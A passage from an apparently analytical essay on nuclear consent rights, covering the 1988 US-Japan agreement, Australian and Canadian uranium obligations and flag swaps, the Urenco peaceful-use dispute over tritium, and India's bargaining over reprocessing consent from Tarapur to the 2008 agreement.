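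The administration had several reasons to put the alliance first. Japan was its most important partner in Asia during the Cold War, and Carter's refusals had damaged America's reputation as a supplier. American supporters of a settlement also wanted to use the consent right gently in order to keep it, because they feared that Japan would otherwise buy its enriched uranium elsewhere, leaving Washington with less influence over what Japan did with its fuel.

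### The talks of 1982 to 1987

The formal talks took 16 rounds, and the first ten, up to September 1984, made no progress. Japan wanted advance consent under the existing agreement, through an administrative arrangement that would not need a vote in the Diet, its parliament. The Americans would grant it only as part of a new agreement that met the requirements of the 1978 act.

The old agreement covered American nuclear material and the plutonium made from it. A new one would also cover plutonium from other suppliers' fuel burned in American-supplied reactors, and would give the United States consent rights over storage and over enrichment to 20% or more. Japan had no legal duty to accept any of these changes before 2003. Canada and Australia had already given Japan advance consent for their uranium, but American plants enriched much of it before it reached Japan, so Japan still needed American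 consent.

Japan changed its position in 1985, and the two sides agreed in substance in January 1987. Yamamura and colleagues judge that Japan gained more than it gave up, because the advance consent covered almost everything the new rights would have restricted. They cite as evidence that Glenn and other American critics wanted to keep the old agreement until it expired.

### The terms of 1988

The treaty, the *Agreement for Cooperation* between the United States and Japan, took effect on 17 July 1988. Article 5 allows Japan to reprocess American-obligated material "if the parties agree". A separate implementing agreement, which entered into force at the same time, then gives that agreement in advance for as long as the treaty lasts. It works through five annexes:

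| Annex | Contents | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokai, Sellafield and La Hague, with associated plutonium plants | Reprocessing, alteration and storage may go ahead |
| 2 | Other sites with separated plutonium, including experimental reactors | Plutonium storage may go ahead |
| 3 | Ordinary power reactors | Spent fuel may leave for the plants in Annex 1 |
| 4 | Facilities still planned or under construction | Japan may later move them to the other annexes by notice |
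| 5 | Rules for transporting plutonium | Shipments of 2 kilograms or more may return to Japan if they follow the rules |

The fourth annex caused the most argument because it extended American consent to plants that did not yet exist. To move a reprocessing plant into Annex 1, Japan must send the United States a notice confirming that it has arranged IAEA safeguards and physical protection. It must also show that the safeguards match either those already in use at a similar plant in Annex 1 or a "safeguards concept", a general design the two governments have agreed for that type of plant. The United States then has 30 days to acknowledge the notice, and may confirm only that the notice has arrived.

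Either government may suspend its consent to prevent a significant increase in proliferation risk or in the threat to its national security. The grounds must be exceptional, such as a material breach of the NPT or withdrawal from it. Only the highest levels of government may decide, and they must first consult the other side and consider the economic effects. The suspension must be no broader or longer than necessary. These terms resemble Euratom's, but Washington may suspend its consent to Japan in part, so it could target a single Japanese plant. During a suspension, material from before 1988 would be subject only to the restrictions of the 1968 agreement, which still included the joint determination.

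Transport was harder to settle. The original Annex 5 covered only air shipments, because a flight would give thieves less time than a sea voyage. The planned route from Europe crossed the Arctic and might have required refuelling in Alaska. In March 1987 the Nuclear Control Institute, an American research group opposed to civil plutonium, published a report on the risk of a crash. Congress responded that December by requiring transport casks to survive a drop from cruising altitude and, unless regulators accepted an equivalent test, the deliberate crash of a cargo aircraft.

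Japan could not develop such a cask in time to supply its new Monju breeder reactor, so in October 1988 the two governments added rules for sea transport. The first ship to sail under them, the *Akatsuki Maru*, left Cherbourg in November 1992 with 1.7 tonnes of plutonium. It sailed round the Cape of Good Hope without stopping at a port, accompanied by a Japanese coast guard vessel with cannon and two helicopters. Japan formally only had to notify Washington of such a voyage, but in practice the two governments had to agree on the transport plan, a requirement that Yamamura and colleagues describe as in effect an American veto.

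### Equal words and unequal trade

Most of the treaty is worded as if the two countries were equals. Reprocessing, retransfer and storage require that "the parties agree", and "either party" may suspend its advance consent. Japan therefore has the same consent rights over what it supplies to the United States as the United States has over what it supplies to Japan.

Two provisions are openly unequal. Japan accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, while the United States accepts them only on its civil activities. The IAEA inspects only some of the eligible American sites. Under Article 12, the United States may end the agreement and demand its material back if Japan explodes any nuclear device, but Japan has the same right only if an American device used Japanese-supplied items or material produced with them.

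The more important inequality was in the trade itself. Nearly all the material and equipment went from the United States to Japan, so in practice only the United States had much occasion to use its consent rights. Yamamura and colleagues count formal equality among Japan's gains but acknowledge that the new wording left this imbalance unchanged.

Even so, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected to the equal wording, complaining that Japan could demand the return of plutonium produced in the United States with Japanese equipment, and that American officials would have to track Japanese components. The wording gave Japan a consent right that would matter only once it supplied something. The treaty counts reactor pressure vessels, control rods and primary coolant pumps as equipment, so if an American power company installed a Japanese pressure vessel under the agreement, the United States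 would need Japan's consent to reprocess that reactor's fuel. Japan would have to notify Washington of the transfer and obtain written confirmation that the treaty applied.

### The case against the agreement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also opposed giving advance consent for plants whose safeguards were still under study. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger objected to the consent's duration and scope. In December 1987 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 15 to 3 to send the agreement back to the President. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee then asked for a legal opinion, which GAO (1988) issued on 29 February as B-230201.

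GAO agreed with the administration that the Atomic Energy Act neither required officials to review each request separately nor prevented them from putting an approval into the agreement itself. But an administration could defeat Congress's purpose in creating the Section 131 review if it avoided the review by granting its approval earlier. GAO therefore concluded that an approval in the agreement had to satisfy both sections of the act.

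In GAO's view, the approval given to Japan met neither requirement. The act required guarantees that Japan would seek consent, but the agreement gave 30 years' consent at the outset, which left Washington with no effective control. GAO also saw no way to be confident that the United States would have timely warning of a diversion throughout that period, since technology, safeguards and relations with Japan could all change. It distinguished the earlier agreements with Sweden, Norway and Finland, under which spent fuel went to two nuclear-weapon states and Washington still decided whether the plutonium could return.

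GAO suggested a compromise in which the agreement would set the conditions for approval and officials would then decide each request under an expedited procedure. This would have given Japan some predictability while preserving reports to Congress. GAO conceded that the statute did not rule out advance approval, so it argued mainly from what Congress had meant to achieve. That is a reasonable basis, but GAO did not hold to its conclusion when it reviewed Euratom's agreement in 1996.

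Milhollin argued that the United States would lose bargaining power if it gave up its control over Japan's plutonium under the new agreement. It controlled more than 80% of that plutonium, and he expected the share to stay above 75% until the next century, so any large Japanese plutonium programme needed American approval. He estimated that Japan could separate more than 80 tonnes of plutonium by 2000 but would need only about 10 tonnes for reactor fuel. He also thought that the United States could use its existing rights to obtain the new agreement's main benefits, better accounting and stronger protection in transit.

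The administration replied that timely warning depended on politics as well as inspections. It argued that Japan was an open democracy with strong public opposition to nuclear weapons and close ties to American laboratories. It also argued that the United States would notice if Japan redirected key personnel and acquired specialised equipment, as it would have to do to build a bomb. Supporters in the Senate added that a refusal would push Japan towards other suppliers, whereas the agreement gave Washington a continuing say in safeguards and security.

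Milhollin answered the argument about timely warning by saying that even if American officials noticed a political change in Japan, they would have no right to act until Japan broke the agreement. This is overstated, because the suspension clause gives breaches and withdrawal from the NPT only as examples, and other exceptional threats could also qualify. But he was right that the burden had shifted to Washington. It could withhold approval under the old agreement without proving anything, but under the new one it would have to justify interrupting a programme it had already approved.

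The supporters' point about other suppliers was sound for future sales but weaker for fuel already in Japan. Buying from Europe would not have freed that fuel from American conditions, which is why Milhollin expected the American share of Japan's plutonium to fall slowly. The administration would have done better to argue that the consent right was worth less than its critics supposed, because it had never used the right to refuse anything. On 21 March 1988 the Senate rejected a resolution of disapproval by 53 votes to 30.

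### What Japan did with its consent

Advance consent protected Japan's programme from changes of government in Washington. The Clinton administration did not encourage civil plutonium use, but Yamamura and colleagues note that it could not legally stop Japan's. Members of Congress who opposed the programme lost the regular reports and waiting periods that had let them intervene.

American influence continued in less formal ways. The treaty required only a notice to add the large new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, to Annex 1, but the two governments still negotiated over its safeguards first. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up as dust and residue inside equipment at a fuel plant in Tokai. The IAEA said it could no longer confirm, to within one significant quantity, that none was missing. The Nuclear Control Institute urged the State Department to seek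 a halt to operations, and Japan worked with American laboratories on better measurements.

Japan still needed US approval for activities outside the agreed programme. In 1999 a British company delivered MOX fuel to the Takahama power station, and investigators then found that the company had falsified inspection data. Japan had advance consent to bring the fuel home but apparently none to send it back, so it had to ask Washington for permission.

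American consent rights thus affected how Japan handled plutonium much more than whether Japan produced it. They delayed some projects in the late 1970s and led Japan to adopt mixed conversion and heavily guarded shipments. But Japan did not give up reprocessing, even when its own experts doubted that it needed more plutonium.

Japan accumulated the predicted surplus, though more slowly than Oplinger and Milhollin had expected. By 2017 it owned about 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, about 11 of them in Japan and the rest abroad. The government had decided in 2016 to close Monju, which had operated for only 250 days in more than 20 years. Rokkasho could separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, but Japan had no specific plans for using most of it.

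### From 2018 to 2026

Article 16 keeps the agreement in force after the first 30 years until one government ends it with six months' notice. The agreement passed the 30-year mark on 17 July 2018 without renegotiation, although the National Security Archive had written in 2017 that it would expire in 2018. Two weeks later, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission announced that Japan would reduce its plutonium stock.

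Reuters reported that American and Chinese pressure had influenced the decision, and other accounts credited Japan's foreign minister, Tarō Kōno. The United States had just gained the power to end the agreement at short notice, which may have increased its influence. But the consent right cannot fully explain the decision, because China's influence did not rest on supplying Japan's fuel. The pledge did not specify how Japan would reduce the stock.

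Neither government appears to have given notice since, so the agreement remains in force in 2026 with no fixed end date. If the United States ended it, Article 16 would keep the consent requirements in force for material already in Japan. It is less clear what would happen to the advance consent. The implementing agreement lasts only as long as the treaty, but Article 11 would survive, and it obliges both governments to make such arrangements and perform them in good faith.

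If the advance consent lapsed, Japan would again have to ask permission each time it wanted to reprocess American-obligated fuel. In 2014, more than 70% of Japan's plutonium was American-obligated. Washington could end the consent without showing an exceptional threat, as it must for a suspension, or waiting for the end of a renewal period, as it must with Euratom. The consent has therefore been easier to end since July 2018 than at any time in its first 30 years.

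## 1977 to 2026: smaller states that hold consent rights over larger ones

Besides US permission, Japan needed permission from Canada and Australia, which supplied some of its uranium and attached their own conditions. Both countries also hold consent rights over the uranium they sell to the United States. These arrangements would be hard to explain if consent rights depended only on power.

### Canada and Australia set terms

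India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada responded by tightening its export terms, even for contracts it had already signed, and gave customers until the end of 1976 to accept the new terms. The European Community and Japan missed the deadline, so Canada stopped shipping uranium to both at the start of 1977. Shipments resumed about a year later, after both had accepted the principle of Canadian consent. Canada and the European Community postponed their argument over reprocessing through an interim arrangement, which an exchange of letters replaced in 1981.

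Within a few years, Canada had therefore won a principle from Euratom that the United States, a far more powerful ally, did not secure until 1996. The market helped Canada because uranium was scarce and expensive in 1977, while enrichment was about to become plentiful. Canada also held out longer than the Carter administration did in 1978.

Australia's 1977 policy requires buyers to get its consent before reprocessing Australian uranium, enriching it to 20% or more, or passing it to a third country. The United States accepted matching rights for Australia and Canada when it renegotiated its agreements with them around 1980. These rights now cover a large share of American reactor fuel. According to GAO's *Agencies Have Sound Procedures for Managing Exchanges but Could Improve Inventory Monitoring* (2016), Australia and Canada produced 47% of the uranium that suppliers delivered to American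 reactors in 2015, and the United States produced only 6%.

The United States gave up little by agreeing to these consent rights, because it does no commercial reprocessing at home and so has had no reason to ask Australia or Canada for permission. It also wanted other countries to accept the same conditions on American fuel.

The United States holds consent rights over Australia too. A May 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025) set out a subsequent arrangement for Australia to send 186 spent fuel assemblies from its OPAL research reactor, near Sydney, to La Hague for reprocessing. The assemblies contained about 425 kilograms of American-obligated uranium and 4 kilograms of American-obligated plutonium, half of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

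Some uranium exporters attach no such conditions. Uzbekistan and Namibia had no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2016, so their uranium arrived there unobligated. American officials told GAO that Kazakhstan and Russia, which did have agreements, had sometimes shipped uranium outside them. To get a consent right, an exporter therefore has to insist on one and risk losing customers to sellers that do not.

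### Keeping track of identical atoms

Once Australian uranium enters an enrichment plant, it mixes with uranium from elsewhere and can no longer be identified. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, from the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, explains that Australia's conditions therefore apply to "Australian Obligated Nuclear Material", an accounting category that also includes plutonium that forms in the fuel.

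Two rules determine how much material counts as Australian-obligated. Under *equivalence*, when Australian uranium loses its separate identity, an equal quantity of equivalent material takes on its obligations. Under *proportionality*, if a given share of the material going into a process is Australian-obligated, the same share of what comes out is too. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, where depositors expect to get their money back but not the same notes and coins.

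Suppose a power company sends 100 tonnes of natural uranium for enrichment, 40 of them Australian-obligated and the rest unobligated, and the plant adds no obligation of its own:

| Stage | Total | Australian-obligated | Unobligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium going in | 100 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Enriched uranium coming out | 10 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium left over | 90 tonnes | 36 tonnes | 54 tonnes |
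| Plutonium in the spent fuel, at 1% | 100 kilograms | 40 kilograms | 60 kilograms |

The company would need Australian consent to reprocess the spent fuel containing those 40 kilograms, which amount to five significant quantities.

It could avoid this with an obligation exchange, also called a flag swap. Before loading the fuel, it finds another firm with at least 4 tonnes of unobligated uranium at the same enrichment. The two firms change their records, and the Australian obligation moves to the other firm's uranium while all the material stays where it is. Australia still has a claim on 4 tonnes of enriched uranium and any plutonium that forms in it, but at a different site.

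The system guarantees that a certain quantity of material stays in peaceful use, but atoms from an Australian mine could still reach a weapon. Critics have raised a broader objection, considered by an Australian parliamentary committee, that a country can buy Australian uranium for its power stations and save its own for bombs. Better accounting would not answer this objection, because a country could do this even if every atom were tracked.

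Swaps can also be open to abuse. In 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the German firm Nukem had set out to evade controls on Australian uranium, including the need for consent to high enrichment. The Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* discusses the affair and records that Australian-obligated material had not yet been part of any swap between countries, although one application had arrived. By contrast, the nuclear industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association (2015), argued that "cumbersome and unpredictable" consent procedures were preventing useful swaps that would not harm non-proliferation.

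### What GAO found in the American records

Australia's trading partners report their holdings of Australian-obligated material to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO). ASNO also keeps an inventory of foreign-obligated material inside Australia, according to its *Output 1.3*. In the United States, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission run a national database that processes about a million transactions a year. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, examined how well the database tracked foreign obligations.

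American facilities made 817 obligation exchanges between October 2003 and November 2015, and 92% of them involved Australian or Canadian obligations. Commercial firms carried out 802 of the exchanges, mostly because customers wanted uranium with particular obligations, or none, and because moving the material itself would have been expensive and risky. One firm told GAO that it "could not operate" without the exchanges.

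GAO tested the records and found them generally accurate. Its main concern was negative balances, which arise when a facility transfers more obligated material on paper than it has. Of the 169 facilities with obligated material, 17 had a negative balance at some point. Most were brief, but one lasted from February 2006 to August 2007 and went uncorrected through three rounds of reconciliation. It arose because the facility had assigned too many obligations to its outgoing shipments.

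Australia and Canada probably would not have noticed. The United States sends them yearly national totals that are not broken down by facility, and most of its reports to foreign partners leave out the number of exchanges. A small supplier's consent right therefore depends heavily on the larger country's bookkeeping. GAO recommended written rules on negative balances and an automatic warning when unobligated enriched uranium ran low, since facilities might need that uranium to correct their accounts. The two agencies neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations.

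### Australia and India

Accounting also held up Australian sales to India, a nuclear-armed state with a far larger population. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement in 2014. An Australian parliamentary committee then advised against export contracts until India met conditions, including some on safeguards and inspections (Davenport 2026, *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India*). Exports also had to wait for an administrative arrangement between the two countries' nuclear authorities. According to *Australia–India uranium deal*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, the main sticking point was how India would account for and report on Australian-obligated material.

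The two prime ministers announced an arrangement on 9 July 2026, nearly 12 years after the agreement. The Indian defence research centre CAPSS (2026) describes it as adding controls beyond the IAEA's safeguards. Neither government has explained how the accounting will work, so outsiders cannot tell which side conceded.

Australia could wait because it had not yet delivered anything, and Canada had not yet delivered the uranium it held back in 1977. The clearest refusals by small suppliers have been refusals to ship. It is much harder to find a documented case of a small supplier turning down a request to reprocess or retransfer uranium that a larger state already had. This does not prove that small suppliers always agree, because a buyer that expects a refusal may never apply, and governments can settle disagreements in private.

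### A European plant and American warheads

Since 2013 the only large commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States has belonged to Urenco. The plant, near Eunice, New Mexico, was meeting about a third of American power stations' enrichment needs by 2026. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities own the rest. Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States settled the terms for bringing European centrifuges into the United States in the Washington Agreement of 1992. Under the agreement, the plant and the uranium it enriches "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes".

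This matters because of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive power of every American nuclear warhead. Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so the government has to keep making more. It does so in power reactors belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company. Workers load rods containing lithium alongside the uranium fuel, and over about 18 months, neutrons from the fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium. Workers then extract the tritium at a government site in South Carolina.

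The reactor makes an ingredient for warheads while it generates electricity for homes, using the same fuel for both. The Energy Department has always insisted on unobligated uranium for this work, meaning that the uranium and the technology used to process it must be free of promises to other countries. This requirement rules out Urenco's product.

### Does the agreement forbid it?

The Washington Agreement restricts "special nuclear material" enriched at the plant and any special nuclear material made by using it. It defines the term as plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and does not mention tritium.

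*Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey 2012), a legal memorandum from the Congressional Research Service, set out two readings of the agreement. On a broad reading, the government may not use Urenco's uranium to make tritium for warheads, because the uranium would serve a military purpose, even if only indirectly. On a narrow reading, the agreement restricts only the enriched uranium and any special nuclear material that comes from it, such as plutonium. Tritium is neither, so the government could use it in a warhead.

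The narrow reading rests mainly on the rule of interpretation that every clause should have some effect. If the restriction on Urenco's uranium already ruled out every indirect military use, the drafters would not have needed to mention material made from it. Garvey adds that the broad reading, taken to its limit, might stop a power station that burns Urenco's fuel from supplying electricity to a military base.

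The word "only" favours the broad reading. A TVA reactor may be mainly a power station, but the agreement does not merely require the uranium's *main* use to be peaceful. American courts also give "great weight" to the executive branch's view of a treaty, and the Energy Department's practice has been consistent.

GAO's *Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014) described the same two readings and did not choose between them. The broad reading seems somewhat stronger. It does not make the clause on further material redundant, because an operator could burn the uranium purely for electricity, which is a peaceful use, and someone could later extract the plutonium for a bomb. Only that clause would clearly cover the plutonium. Making tritium is different, because the operator deliberately loads the lithium rods and uses the uranium to irradiate them. The example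 of the military base remains awkward for the broad reading. The 1996 agreement between the United States and Euratom expressly allows bases to draw power from the public grid, but the Washington Agreement has no such provision.

An American official told the Congressional Research Service that the Euratom agreement also barred Urenco's uranium from military use. Garvey doubted that the agreement applied, because its definition of "equipment" covers complete reactors and any other items the two sides have jointly designated. According to the State Department, they have never designated enrichment technology.

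Urenco prefers the narrow reading. In July 2005 its managers put the question to the Joint Committee, through which the British, Dutch and German governments supervise the company. By Urenco's account, the committee confirmed that the plant's enriched uranium was for peaceful purposes but did not restrict sales to TVA or distinguish between reactors that made tritium and other reactors. The State Department replied that a private company's opinion carries no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments.

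A 1999 agreement with Australia is much clearer. It set terms for bringing SILEX, an Australian method of enriching uranium with lasers, to the United States. The text excludes "any military purpose", and its definition of material includes by-products such as tritium. President Clinton acknowledged in his message to Congress that the assurances to Australia ruled out using the material for tritium production, weapons or naval propulsion. Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, had thus obtained a legal limit on what the United States could do with a plant on American soil. The United States was giving up very little at that stage, because it had no commercial SILEX plant in operation when the two governments agreed to the limit.

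### Did the allies bind the United States?

Several facts suggest that they did. GAO's *NNSA Should Clarify Long-Term Uranium Enrichment Mission Needs* (2018) cites a planning document from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads. The document records that partner countries have repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States will not use their material to make tritium. GAO does not name the countries.

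American engineers have also had to account for foreign obligations on individual components. When USEC was developing an American centrifuge plant at Piketon, Ohio, it bought some foreign equipment for moving uranium in and out of the centrifuges. It then had to design a bypass around that equipment for military work, and the foreign government agreed to the solution. In 2026 the 16 centrifuges running at Piketon still could not produce unobligated uranium, because they contained a foreign part.

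The government also kept to its rule when doing so became harder. In 1998, an interagency review had recommended using unobligated uranium, assuming that American supplies were "ample". USEC closed the last plant with American enrichment technology in May 2013, and GAO urged the government to reconsider. Committees under the National Security Council did so between 2014 and 2016 and concluded that the international agreements did not permit the United States or its partners to use obligated uranium for tritium.

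The last part of that conclusion suggests a different explanation, that the rule suited American policy. The United States has supplied far more nuclear material under peaceful-use conditions than it has received. State Department officials told GAO that if Washington used European-obligated uranium for tritium, other countries could claim a right to do the same with American-obligated uranium. They thought it best to interpret American promises as strictly as they wanted other countries to interpret their own. The American agreement with India, for instance, expressly forbids using by-products such as tritium in weapons.

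The European governments would also have had little legal power to enforce the rule, because the Washington Agreement provides only that the parties "shall consult as necessary" if they disagree about its meaning. The United States has also not obtained enriched uranium for tritium directly from Britain, although this appears to be legal. State Department officials told GAO that a 1958 defence agreement between the two countries does not prevent it. NNSA officials said the US government was unlikely to do so, and the State Department had earlier objected in principle to relying on a foreign supplier for national security needs.

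The plain wording of the SILEX agreement binds the United States. With Urenco, the evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. The allies obtained an ambiguous promise by supplying something the United States wanted. Washington then chose the stricter interpretation, largely because it wants to protect the many similar promises other countries have made to it. An ally whose condition did not serve such an American interest could not count on the same treatment.

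### What the restriction costs

After 2013 the government had to make its remaining unobligated uranium last. Obligation exchanges helped, and in 2014 and 2015 three of TVA's fuel suppliers each made one to set aside unobligated uranium for tritium. But an exchange only moves obligations from one batch of uranium to another, and the total unobligated stock shrinks as the reactors burn it, so NNSA also turned to diluting highly enriched uranium, including material from old warheads. In 2015 it estimated that four such measures would cost about $1.1 billion over ten years and extend the supply from 2027 to between 2038 and 2041.

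GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), published in August, gives the current position. The United States still cannot enrich unobligated uranium. Its stocks should meet military needs until the 2040s, and NNSA is pursuing three projects to replace them:

- A commercial operator will run large American centrifuges at Piketon, with limited production from 2030. At full output they would supply about a fifth of the enrichment that tritium production needs.
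- A pilot plant in Tennessee will use a smaller American centrifuge. NNSA expects it to start in 2035 and switch to highly enriched uranium around 2049.
- A much larger plant, also free of foreign obligations, will supply most of the long-term need.

NNSA puts the total cost at about $140 billion through 2105, but only part of that can be attributed to the allies' condition. By the 2050s the military will need about 1.7 million units of enrichment work a year, 1.2 million for naval reactors and 500,000 for tritium. The condition does not account for the naval share, because the navy's ships run on highly enriched uranium, which the New Mexico plant does not make. Dividing the cost in proportion to the work would put about $41 billion on tritium. Even that overstates the condition's cost, because the government would probably want a domestic source for its warheads anyway. The $1.1 billion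 for stretching the existing stock is a better guide, although it covers only ten years. Much of that spending would have been unnecessary if TVA could have bought from Urenco.

### A fixed rule is not a veto

The Washington Agreement sets one permanent limit on the use of the plant and its uranium, rather than giving the European governments case-by-case consent. They cannot approve one batch of tritium and refuse the next, or withhold approval to gain concessions on other issues, unless the United States asks to change the terms.

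The limit also does not cover tritium that the United States makes with its own uranium and centrifuges. Once the new American plants are running, the European condition will still cover everything the New Mexico plant produces, but the weapons programme will not need it.

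## 1963 to 2026: India bargains for reprocessing consent

### The Tarapur agreement

Urenco still supplies American power stations, so ongoing trade supports the condition on its uranium. At Tarapur, on India's west coast north of Mumbai, the United States tried to enforce a consent right over spent fuel after it had stopped supplying fuel.

General Electric made the Tarapur power station's two reactors, which had a combined output of about 380 megawatts. The cooperation agreement behind the sale, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement* (1971), took effect in October 1963 for thirty years. The United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium Tarapur needed, and India promised to run the reactors only on that uranium and on material produced from it.

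India could reprocess the spent fuel at home after a "joint determination" that the agreement's safeguards would work at the plant. Japan accepted much the same formula in 1968. India could also avoid this requirement by taking Tarapur's plutonium out of the agreement and putting an equal quantity of other plutonium in. Both governments had to accept the measurements, and the total amount of plutonium under safeguards would have stayed the same.

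Two features of the agreement later weakened the American position. India had stated on the record that it accepted controls on the reactors because they would run only on American fuel, which gave it grounds to argue that the controls depended on the supply of that fuel. The agreement also had no clause extending the controls on spent fuel beyond October 1993, when the 1971 safeguards agreement between the two governments and the IAEA was also due to end.

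### The United States stops supplying

After India's 1974 nuclear test, the 1978 act made full-scope safeguards a condition of further fuel exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. India refused to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors. Carter's officials argued that two pending applications for Tarapur fuel were exempt because of their filing dates and planned shipping dates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected that the officials had not supported this claim and that it appeared to contradict earlier official testimony. Carter approved the exports anyway. In 1980 the Senate voted 48 to 46 not to block them, as ThePrint recounts, but only one of the two shipments arrived.

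Carter did not want the Soviet Union to take America's place. According to *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a historian's conference paper, his officials had settled on France as an alternative by late 1979.

Washington still claimed control over the spent fuel. According to an April 1981 news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, an American official told Indian visitors that this control would outlast the supply. The Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982) records that India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963. He listed two disagreements with Washington, over reprocessing and over what would happen to the material after 1993.

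In July 1982 Reagan's government proposed that France supply the fuel and that the 1963 agreement otherwise stay as it was. France told India that it did not object to reprocessing but wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993. France and India announced a deal in November.

The French deal kept Tarapur running without settling whether India needed American consent to reprocess. *Making A Mess*, an Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, argued that India should have settled the question before it released the United States from its duty to supply. The criticism was fair, because the Americans needed India's agreement to the change of supplier, and India used that bargaining power to get fuel.

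### Tarapur after 1993

The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief for the American side, argued that the United States could still prevent India from extracting the plutonium. According to the brief, India claimed a right to use the plutonium for any purpose, including weapons, after 1993. The brief recommended suspending the French deliveries until India gave assurances, and if necessary ending the agreement and calling in American development loans. It urged Washington to act soon because Washington could not threaten to stop the deliveries once they had ended.

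France supplied Tarapur's fuel until 1993. The plant's operators then planned to make MOX fuel with plutonium from the spent fuel stored at the site, and thought this could keep the reactors running until 2010. India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium* reports that an American embassy official warned Washington would react "very sharply" to reprocessing.

Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) reported in February 1994 that the United States had conceded India's right to reprocess Tarapur's fuel. The evidence was weak. The IAEA had cleared India's plan to use locally made MOX fuel, and an Indian analyst took the clearance as a sign that Washington had softened. But the IAEA's clearance was not American consent, and Washington may only have stopped pressing its claim.

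The consent right kept some value for a time after American supply ended. Spent fuel was still stored at Tarapur in 1993, so American objections may have helped restrain India for a decade. But during that decade India was receiving French fuel under the American agreement, which gave it a reason to keep the arrangement going. Once those deliveries stopped, the United States could threaten only a diplomatic reaction. Although the United States was much more powerful than India throughout, it never got India to accept its interpretation of the agreement.

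### Why India wanted consent before it bought anything

In a joint statement on 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would seek full civil nuclear cooperation. India would keep its weapons, but it would separate its civil plants from its military ones and put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards.

India made reprocessing a condition because its long-term energy plans depended on plutonium. It has little good uranium ore and intends to use plutonium from ordinary reactors to fuel breeder reactors. If India could not reprocess imported fuel, that fuel would produce electricity once and then sit in storage.

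Washington at first resisted giving long-term consent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving Forward on the US-India Nuclear Deal* (2010) attributes this to a 1982 presidential memorandum that reserved such consent for Europe and Japan. Safeguards were another obstacle, since India had not offered to put any of its reprocessing plants under inspection. Outlook India's *The Heart of the Matter* reports that India proposed, as a compromise, to build a separate, safeguarded plant for American fuel.

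The agreement also needed changes to American law and to the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, let the President waive several provisions of the Atomic Energy Act, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The most important waiver covered the requirement for full-scope safeguards, which India would not accept. Congress kept the requirement for consent to reprocessing, so India still had to negotiate for that consent.

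In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its export guidelines at the Bush administration's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The exemption allowed other members to sell reactors and fuel to India even though it had not accepted full-scope safeguards. By securing the exemption, the United States gave India a choice of suppliers, so India could now buy from France or Russia if American terms on reprocessing were too strict.

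Congress approved the bilateral agreement that autumn, and it took effect on 6 December 2008.

### The agreement of 2008

Article 6 of the U.S.-India *Agreement for Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* grants consent in the present tense ("the Parties grant each other consent to reprocess"). But India could not use this consent until it had built a new national plant under IAEA safeguards and the two governments had agreed on procedures for it. If either government asked for talks on the procedures, they had to begin within six months and finish within a year.

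India may use the separated plutonium only in safeguarded facilities, which keeps it out of India's weapons programme and any breeder reactor that inspectors cannot visit. The NTI, an American non-profit, notes that India kept its plutonium-producing breeder reactor outside safeguards. Imported fuel could still free India's own uranium for weapons, as critics of Australia's exports argued. Under Article 2, the agreement may not interfere with India's unsafeguarded activities.

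The fuel-supply assurances in Article 5 show the influence of Tarapur. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies failed anyway, the two governments would convene a group of friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. In return, India accepted permanent safeguards on its civil plants but reserved the right to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped.

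The American negotiators also closed a gap in the 1963 agreement. Article 16 of the later agreement keeps the conditions on reprocessing, storage, retransfer, peaceful use and safeguards in force after that agreement ends, for as long as the material remains in India and is usable.

This protection has a weakness. The surviving article contains Washington's consent to reprocessing as well as the conditions on it, but the power to suspend that consent is in Article 14, which does not survive. If Washington ended the agreement and left its material in India, India could argue that it still had permission to reprocess the material and that nobody could suspend that permission.

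The United States could avoid this by demanding its material back before the agreement ended. It would first have to consult India, giving special consideration to keeping India's reactors running, and then pay fair market value and the costs of removal. India would also have to hand over the material.

The agreement applies only to items that either country transfers under it, so it did not resolve the dispute over the old fuel at Tarapur.

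### The arrangement of 2010

India used its prospective reactor orders to get the reprocessing procedures it wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010), the Indian government reportedly insisted on a reprocessing arrangement before signing contracts with American reactor companies.

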